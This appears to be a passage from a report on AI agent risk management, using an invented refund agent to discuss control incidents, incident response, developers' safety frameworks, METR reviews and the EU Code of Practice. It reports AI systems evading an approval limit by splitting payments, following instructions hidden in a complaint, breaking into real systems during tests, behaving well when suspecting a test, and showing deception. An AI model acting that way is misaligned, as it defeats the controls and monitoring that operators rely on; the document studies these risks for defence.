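The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

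The table applies this definition to the refund agent, whose details and figures are again invented.

| Failure | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a $380 refund into two payments of $190 to avoid the $200 approval limit | Yes | Nobody told it to, and the split defeats a control |
| The agent pays a thief who hid instructions in a complaint | No | An attacker directed the payment |
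| The agent keeps paying under the old 30-day return rule | No | The retailer's own instructions call for the payments |
| The agent refunds the wrong one of two similar items | Probably not | A $60 mistake is hardly significant |
| The agent is down for a weekend | No | The agent takes no action |

A retailer that logged only control incidents would miss most of its losses. It needs a broader rule for its own log, such as recording every event that caused a wrong payment, a leak or a stall, or would have caused one without a control. It should still mark which events are control incidents, because an agent that works around one limit may work around others.

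The new category fills a gap in older definitions. US law defines a cybersecurity incident largely as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The refund agent, for example, is authorised to use the payment tool. The agencies now treat an AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but a control incident can also involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

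In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That wording is harder to apply to a customer-service agent, because if the customer counts as the user, a customer's successful fraud is within the user's intent.

### Deciding in advance what stops the agent

The first of the five stages, prepare, has two practices, one of which covers technical controls. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits clearly, restrict the agent's network connections and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often, which is another reason to build payment limits into the payment tool.

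The other practice covers the organisation and calls for criteria for recognising incidents, severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now two companies could rate the same event quite differently.

Drills matter because few organisations are ready to respond to AI failures, according to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). In one drill run by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos after analysts have used it on a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The retailer's first drill could be much simpler and test whether the employee on duty on a Saturday night can find the switch for the payment tool.

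The agencies also recommend a control policy that specifies the response to each defined scenario and, where possible, enforces it automatically. The retailer's policy might look like this.

| Signal | Automatic response | Who may restart the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay a card that is not on the order | Reject the payment and log a near-miss | No stop needed |
| The agent makes its 30th payment within one clock hour | Switch off the payment tool | The refund manager |
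| The agent pays twice for the same item | Switch off the payment tool | The refund manager, once the order record is correct |
| A reply contains another customer's address | Hold all replies and switch off the look-up tool | The head of operations |

The limit of 30 payments an hour balances false alarms against losses. If requests arrived independently at an average of 14 an hour and the agent paid all of them, it would reach 30 by chance about once in ten months. With the $200 limit on each payment, a malfunctioning agent could lose at most $6,000 in an hour. Real demand varies more than this, so the retailer would need a higher limit for the week after Christmas.

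Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises operators to draw up a containment decision tree before an incident. It should show what they can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. If the operator switches off only the payment tool, the refund agent can still look up orders and hand requests to staff. Staff would need 28 minutes to handle an hour's 14 requests at two minutes each, so a false alarm in the daytime would take little of their time. At night the queue would grow until morning, and a large retailer would need to schedule callbacks automatically to comply with California's 15-minute rule.

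### Detecting what the agent does

In the detect stage, operators monitor for unexpected activity, then validate and secure the monitors themselves. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. Chris Painter, the president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for monitoring because there is so much data to examine. Monitoring is easier for the retailer because its most important signals are simple counts and a person can read a sample of its about 330 daily requests.

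The retailer could validate its monitor by planting fake violations, such as a simulated payment to the wrong card, and checking whether they trigger an alert. Even if the monitor catches all 20 of 20 planted cases, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is 14%. Planted cases also test only the failures someone thought to plant. None of the signals in the policy would reveal the outdated return period. Someone has to audit completed refunds against the current rules to find that error, perhaps with the help of the kind of statistical monitor described earlier.

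The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which records the conclusions of an expert roundtable, identifies late detection as one of the main problems. Suppose a fault in the order record leads the refund agent to make five duplicate $60 refunds an hour. An alarm that stops the agent after an hour limits the loss to $300. If nobody notices for a 60-hour weekend, the loss is $18,000, nine times the retailer's monthly tolerance.

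### Keeping evidence and restarting

The respond stage consists of collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and of shutting down the undesired activity. The agencies list evidence first, but the retailer should not delay a stop to gather it. It can avoid the choice by logging everything it will need as the agent works:

- the customer's message and the agent's reply
- the version of the model and the instructions in force
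- every tool call, with its inputs, result and time
- the order record as the agent saw it
- the alarm, the time of the stop and the name of anyone who intervened

The copy of the order record is the easiest of these to forget. In the duplicate refund from the STPA example, the reviewer's payment was not yet in the record when the agent read it. The overnight update added the payment, so an investigator who opened the live record the next morning would conclude that the agent had ignored a refund already in the record.

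The retailer also may not be able to recreate the failure later, because the same model may respond differently to the same request. Others may not trust its log, either. In a self-check for companies, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their evidence, or could only say they had found no sign of it. Storing a copy where neither the agent nor the refund team can alter it would help. The log contains customers' addresses, so the retailer has to protect it as carefully as the accounts.

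In the recover stage, the operator verifies and strengthens containment before the agent resumes work. The retailer would find the cause, fix it and test the fix on a copy of the agent with a simulated payment tool. One successful test is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the fault still appears in 20% of attempts, a single replay of the original request will run without error 80% of the time, but fourteen replays in a row will do so less than 5% of the time.

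Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to learn the relevant risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This approach suits a laboratory's research project better than a refund queue, where waiting for an executive could cost thousands of dollars. The retailer would do better to let any employee on duty stop the agent, and let only a named manager whose bonus doesn't depend on a short queue restart it.

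### Reporting, and who is responsible

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. If a customer's address leaks, the retailer would tell the customer and the developer of the rented model. It is less clear whether the retailer must tell the government. The rule that will make cyber incident reporting mandatory for critical US infrastructure was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Even once the rule is in force, it may not cover an agent that misuses access its operator gave it.

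More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) cited the AI Action Plan's instruction to build AI into existing incident response practice. NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

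NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and helping model developers prepare among the areas that still need work. NIST's general guide to incident response also needs an update. NIST last revised it in April 2025, for the first time since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations*.

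NIST also lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as needing clarification, so its report does not settle who must act when these are different parties. This can cause practical as well as legal problems. Suppose the developer releases a faulty update on a Friday evening, and the retailer's agent starts telling customers that refunds are on their way without paying them. Only the developer knows what changed, only the retailer can take the agent offline, and the customers will be the first to notice the missing money. The retailer's contract should therefore require the developer to announce updates, preserve its logs after an incident and answer an emergency number at weekends. The retailer also has to give customers a way to report missing refunds without going through the agent.

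Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) describes separate advice for organisations that adopt agents. It warns that complex agents can make it difficult to trace decisions or assign responsibility. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also addresses deployers in its incident response framework, but says the document is not a list of best practices. A retailer that wants concrete steps will probably have to adapt the October practices, which were written mainly for AI laboratories.

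### What the practices offer victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The practices include a channel for outsiders' reports and coordination with affected parties, but both depend on the company whose agent caused the harm. A victim may not know which company that is, or even that the intruder was an AI agent.

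Another company's agent could break into the retailer's order system. SANS asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. These questions usefully supplement the October practices, which deal mostly with the company whose agent caused the breach.

The practices are also voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them, although NSA and the other agencies strongly encourage every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face break-in exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' security and in the regulation of AI. Voluntary practices can help only with the security flaws.

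### Incident databases and loss rates

A loss rate for AI systems, like a crash rate for driverless cars, needs a count of losses and a measure of exposure. Public databases record only some of the losses and don't measure exposure. In mid-2025 the AI Incident Database, a research project, held 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, was adding about 330 reports a month, a pace that would match the other database's total in three and a half months. The totals therefore depend heavily on how each project collects and counts its cases.

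Public reports also favour unusual events. A leak may reach the newspapers, but 50 wrong refunds a month will not.

Pooled private records would be much more informative. At one leak in five years, one retailer would need about 50 years to observe ten leaks. If 100 similar retailers shared their records, they could expect about 20 leaks among 12 million requests in one year. Twenty leaks would give an estimated rate of 1 in 600,000 requests, with a 95% range from about 1 in 980,000 to 1 in 390,000. The range would be wider if most of the retailers rented the same model, since their leaks would then not be independent.

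Companies would also have to count the same things to pool their records. Sean McGregor, who presented the AI Incident Database at the NIST workshop, divided incidents into unintentional harm, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse, and pointed to common data fields as a next step. The categories overlap because, he argued, misuse is also a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. The essential fields for loss rates would be the cost, the cause, the model version and the number of requests handled in the same period.

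Companies have reasons to keep loss records private, since publicizing a leak can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems confidentially. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between ongoing exchanges meant for learning and formal reports to a government body. Loss records would fit the ongoing exchanges better, provided that companies also reported the months in which nothing went wrong.

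## Developers' own risk frameworks and their outside review

The developers of the largest AI models are most concerned about harms for which no company has loss records, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. They manage these risks under frameworks they write themselves. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. One of these frameworks probably covers the refund agent's rented model, but the retailer has no say in it.

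### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

The table summarises three frameworks. The OpenAI row describes the version of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind row that of September 2025.

| Framework | Main risks with thresholds | What a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Safeguards against misuse and theft; monitoring inside the company | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
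| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", also during development | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research | Tighter security against theft; a safety case before release | The company's own governance bodies |

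Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its lowest threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to use filters to block dangerous answers, exempt only trusted users from them, pay outsiders who find ways around the filters, and guard the models against theft.

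Another threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier pace, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling applies to progress, not researchers' output. Suppose a developer normally makes a ninefold gain in a year by tripling both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

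In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in the February 2026 rewrite. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay a model that is past the research threshold, as needed, if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

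OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" covers models that could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

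### What outsiders cannot reuse

Another company would struggle to apply Anthropic's research threshold to itself, because Anthropic measures the threshold against its own staff and fastest past progress. The tests are also hard to reuse. Since 2024 Anthropic has not specified them in advance, and instead requires its staff to argue from the best evidence available at the time. Much of that evidence is private. Anthropic gives each full risk report to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version, and it must disclose that it has made redactions.

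Anthropic can also amend the policy without outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

Some amendments change the thresholds themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. Still, the results in the February and August risk reports were measured against different thresholds.

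Outsiders also can't easily check whether a promised safeguard is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. A capability threshold can't reveal such a gap, because the filters don't change what the model is capable of.

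### The case for flexible frameworks

Developers have good reasons not to fix every detail of their frameworks in advance. There is no record of catastrophes caused by AI from which to calculate a risk limit, and a test that is hard for current models may be useless within months. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in its policy's version history. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one set three days late because its staff were still improving the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

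The second reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the company for, among other things, dropping the unilateral pause. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

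The argument from competition is hard to dismiss, but a company can use it to justify almost any release. Anthropic has a partial check for cases where the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, and the company must describe what it knows about its competitors' safeguards.

Companies may also have both safety and commercial motives for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help a terrorist, so it shouldn't be published. But Anthropic may also redact trade secrets. A fact about training methods may be both commercially valuable and important for judging the risk, and the public can't tell how the company weighed the two.

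The need for new tests is a strong reason to let a developer change its tests quickly, but a weaker reason to let it loosen a threshold on its own, because that means deciding how much risk other people should bear.

### Capability as a source of risk

The frameworks set limits on what models can do, but capabilities "are only the source of risk", as Murray and colleagues write. The actual risk also depends on who attacks, which targets they choose and what obstacles they face. Capability tests are also imperfect, since one benchmark score may reflect several skills.

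In the earlier event tree for the refund agent, which uses invented figures, a $200 payment limit cut the expected loss from malicious instructions by 96% without changing the model's capabilities. A scenario model captures this reduction in risk, which a capability threshold misses.

Thresholds have a practical advantage. A developer can test a capability before release, when there are no attacks to count, and a crude threshold that prompts action in time may be more useful than a careful estimate made too late. Anthropic's policy now goes beyond thresholds by requiring each risk report to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, which is residual risk in the ordinary sense.

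Developers usually express their risk assessments in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a rating that nobody can compare with a numerical limit such as aviation's. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it.

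### Safety cases

A developer can argue more directly for the safety of one system with a safety case. It starts with a claim about a stated system in a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, so that an outsider can dispute a particular step. The retailer's main claim might be that its agent, with its present model, tools and limits, will lose no more than $2,000 a month on wrong refunds. Five supporting claims could be:

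1. The hazard analysis found every important way to pay a wrong refund.
2. Staff labelled the calibration cases correctly.
3. This month's requests resemble those cases.
4. The payment tool enforces the $200 limit.
5. The retailer would notice a change in time to stop the agent.

Suppose the retailer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the retailer would have to be about 99% sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues see this as a general problem with quantifying safety cases, and say it partly affects their own scenario models.

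As with errors across an agent's steps, the chance that the whole argument holds depends on whether failures overlap. It is 77% if failures are independent, but could be anywhere from 75% to 95% if they are not. The remaining 23% in the independent case is the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the chance of an excessive loss, because the agent might be safe for reasons the retailer never wrote down.

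Confidence can also grow when several arguments support the same claim. If either of two independent arguments would establish a claim, and each is 80% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both structures. Its case on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur. To support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, Anthropic offers four separate grounds, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Two of the grounds support only the conclusion that such unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but all four together are meant to support the conclusion that it is "very unlikely".

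Combining these grounds works only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the new alignment tests and much of the reassuring experience with older models could be misleading for the same reason.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can audit such arguments yet. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra argues that reviewers should first make the evidence public, so that researchers can develop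 the standards an audit would need.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) then prepared a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

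Two more reviews, both of the August report, followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and METR (2026) wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Review | Evidence available to METR | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | The February report and some private material | The report does not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
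| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | The risk is probably low |
| November: automated research | The private August report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold |

In October, METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance is fragile, since capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change within months. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review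 but did neither.

METR had much better access for the November review, where it disagreed with Anthropic about how to report one estimate. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, but it determines whether a threshold of two has been met.

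On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done. Under the policy, it must therefore now obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers models past the threshold and omits information important for judging the risk.

The public still can't check the most important evidence. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,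 so a second evaluator might have read the same data differently.

### Access for evaluators

A review's value depends heavily on its terms. For a brief assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

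On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

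Preparing material for an outside evaluator can reveal incidents that a developer has overlooked. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

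Reviews of a single company are difficult to compare. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same process, which makes the exercise closer to a general method than any company's own framework. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Others could repeat the exercise only if the companies granted them similar access.

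Internal standards can still change what a company does. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is costly, so the decision is good evidence that the tests affect what OpenAI releases. But the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern capabilities rather than behaviour, so an outsider could not have used them to predict the decision.

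### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has given these frameworks a common outline. The safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must write a framework that includes:

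- measurable risk tiers, defined at least by capabilities, with reasons for choosing them
- the safeguards it expects to need at each tier
- a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far
- the points at which it will run lighter tests between full evaluations
- the people responsible for managing each risk
- any influence that outsiders, including governments, have on decisions to proceed
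- the process for updating the framework

The Code partly addresses the criticism of capability thresholds by also requiring developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But these estimates can be in words rather than numbers, and developers choose their own risk tiers, so two signatories can still accept different levels of risk. Developers may also amend their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why, and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

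Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in another way that it does. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

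Some developers now keep a separate document for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match the Code and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI explains there that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has two such documents. Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance document contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, the omission is serious for automated research, because developers can do that work with models they never release.

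## What a reusable framework would have to contain

A retailer that rents a model cannot rely on the developer's framework to manage its refund agent, and no other published method covers everything it needs. The table compares the methods using the five questions from the opening section.

| Method | Output | Data needed | Main assumption | Action it triggers | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
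| Process frameworks | Assigned tasks and records | Knowledge of the organisation | Organised work reduces losses | Whatever the organisation chooses | The process, but not the organisation's own criteria |
| Conformal risk control and Learn then Test | A threshold for acting alone | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases | Future cases resemble past ones | A hand-over below the threshold | Yes, with the labelled cases |
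| Failure-rate estimates | An upper limit on a rate | Checked cases and a measure of exposure | A constant rate and independent cases | None until someone compares the rate with a tolerance | Yes, with the records |
| Scenario models | A range of losses | Probabilities and costs, often from experts | The analysts found the important scenarios | None, but they help in choosing controls | The arithmetic, but experts may disagree |
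| STPA | Unsafe actions and constraints | A description of who controls what | The description is complete | A change in design | The steps, but two analysts may get different lists |
| Incident practices | A response plan and a log | Alerts and records | Somebody notices the failure | A stop, an investigation and a restart | The practices, but not the private log |
| Developers' frameworks | A decision on safeguards or release | Capability tests and private evidence | Capability indicates risk | Stronger safeguards or a delay | Rarely |

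None of these methods determines how much loss an organisation should tolerate. Conformal risk control takes the tolerated loss as an input, a scenario model produces a loss that somebody still has to decide whether to accept, and NIST leaves each organisation to set its own level. A new model could also invalidate the retailer's calibration cases, failure rates and event tree all at once.

STPA leaves out probability, while a scenario model requires a probability at every step. The retailer can use both by first listing the unsafe actions and then estimating their frequency. Capability thresholds and scenario models are harder to reconcile, because only a scenario model accounts for controls such as the $200 payment limit.

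The duplicate refund shows how to combine methods. Using STPA, the retailer finds that the agent may read an outdated order record, so it tracks the number of items refunded twice as a key risk indicator. It then uses a simple scenario model to estimate the loss per hour, which determines how quickly its alarm must work. A calibrated threshold would help little, because a score based on the same outdated record would rate the second refund as correct.

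If the retailer picks a threshold because it produced few errors on the calibration cases, the retailer needs fresh cases to apply a simple bound such as 3/n. Reusing the calibration cases would make the estimate too low.

### The precedent of medical devices

Medical device makers have long used a common process in which each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The process comes from ISO 14971, first published in 2000. The current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

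*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) describes six steps for the manufacturer: plan the work, assess the risks, control them, evaluate the overall residual risk, review the work before sale, and collect information during production and use. Top management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking into account regulations, technical standards and the concerns of people affected. The manufacturer keeps a file that links each hazard to its analysis, its controls and its residual risk.

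The criteria go into the plan at the start, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* applies the same rule to AI that classifies medical data.

The standard has been central to device approval in most jurisdictions since its 2007 edition, according to the *Open ventilator evaluation framework*. It prescribes no particular tools for assessing risk, which helps it fit very different devices. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the European version of the 2007 edition, says that authorities had seen manufacturers comply better with the law when they used the standard, but gives no figures.

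The same document lists seven points where the standard departed from EU law or might seem to. One was that the standard let manufacturers choose their own threshold, while the law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), writing for the organisations that assess devices for the EU market, objected that a strict reading of the law gave no clear point at which to stop reducing risk, and warned that patients could lose access to safe and affordable devices. Van Vroonhoven reports that the 2019 edition of the standard no longer conflicts with the EU's newer device regulations.

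But the freedom to set criteria leads to varied processes and performance across similar devices, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* (Luxardo, Tase and colleagues, 2026). The review also found little guidance on how to judge the risk that remains after controls, although it covered only 11 studies besides the standard.

Recalls of AI medical devices suggest that a common process should also specify what evidence a company needs before launch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the usual US route. That route does not require a forward-looking trial in people.

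Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Neither team compared manufacturers that follow ISO 14971 with manufacturers that don't, so the effect of the standard remains unknown.

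### Ten required contents

ISO 14971 excludes business risk, so the retailer could borrow its structure but would have to add its own financial losses to the list of harms. The failures and gaps described in the earlier sections suggest ten things that a reusable framework should require every organisation to write down.

1. Scope and operating conditions. A system calibrated on one computer network failed completely on another's traffic. The framework should state which cases the system may handle and where the others go.
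2. A list of losses, each with a unit. The list has to include losses that fall on other people, such as underpaid refunds.
3. A numerical tolerance for each loss. A retailer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could go on paying 50 wrong refunds a month. The tolerance should also be absolute, because Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can creep up unnoticed when developers compare each model only with an earlier one. If the retailer accepted 10% more errors with every update, wrong refunds would more than double after eight updates.
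4. An estimation method, with its sample size and assumptions. A sample of 50 requests would usually contain no wrong refunds even if the agent paid 50 a month.
5. Controls with tested effectiveness. A filter on replies is useless if it relies on the same wrong record as the agent. A drawing of the system can't show how often a control works, so someone has to test it with planted faults.
6. Triggers, and the action each requires. Without an alarm that switches off the payment tool, duplicate refunds could continue for a whole weekend.
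7. Rules for re-testing after a change. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that one more approved modification a year went with a 28% higher risk of recall. Complicated devices may simply need more modifications, but the result is a good reason to test again after each one.
8. Incident records. Crash reports without mileage can't give a crash rate, so records need a measure of use. They also need a space for the repair, since Ziosi and colleagues report that few AI incidents lead to any visible corrective action.
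9. Named decision-makers. The agent kept paying under the old return rule because updating its instructions was nobody's job.
10. Evidence that an outsider can check. The public learned of the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters only because the company disclosed it.

### A one-page framework for the refund agent

The two tables below fit on one page. The figures are invented, and most come from the earlier examples. "J" marks each place where judgement replaces data.

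| Loss | Tolerance | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $2,000 a month (J) | $1,200 a month, with a 95% upper limit of $3,800 | Two errors in a random audit of 1,000 requests, at an average of $60 |
| Leaks of customer data | One in five years (J) | One in ten years (J) | A fault tree, with one branch tested |
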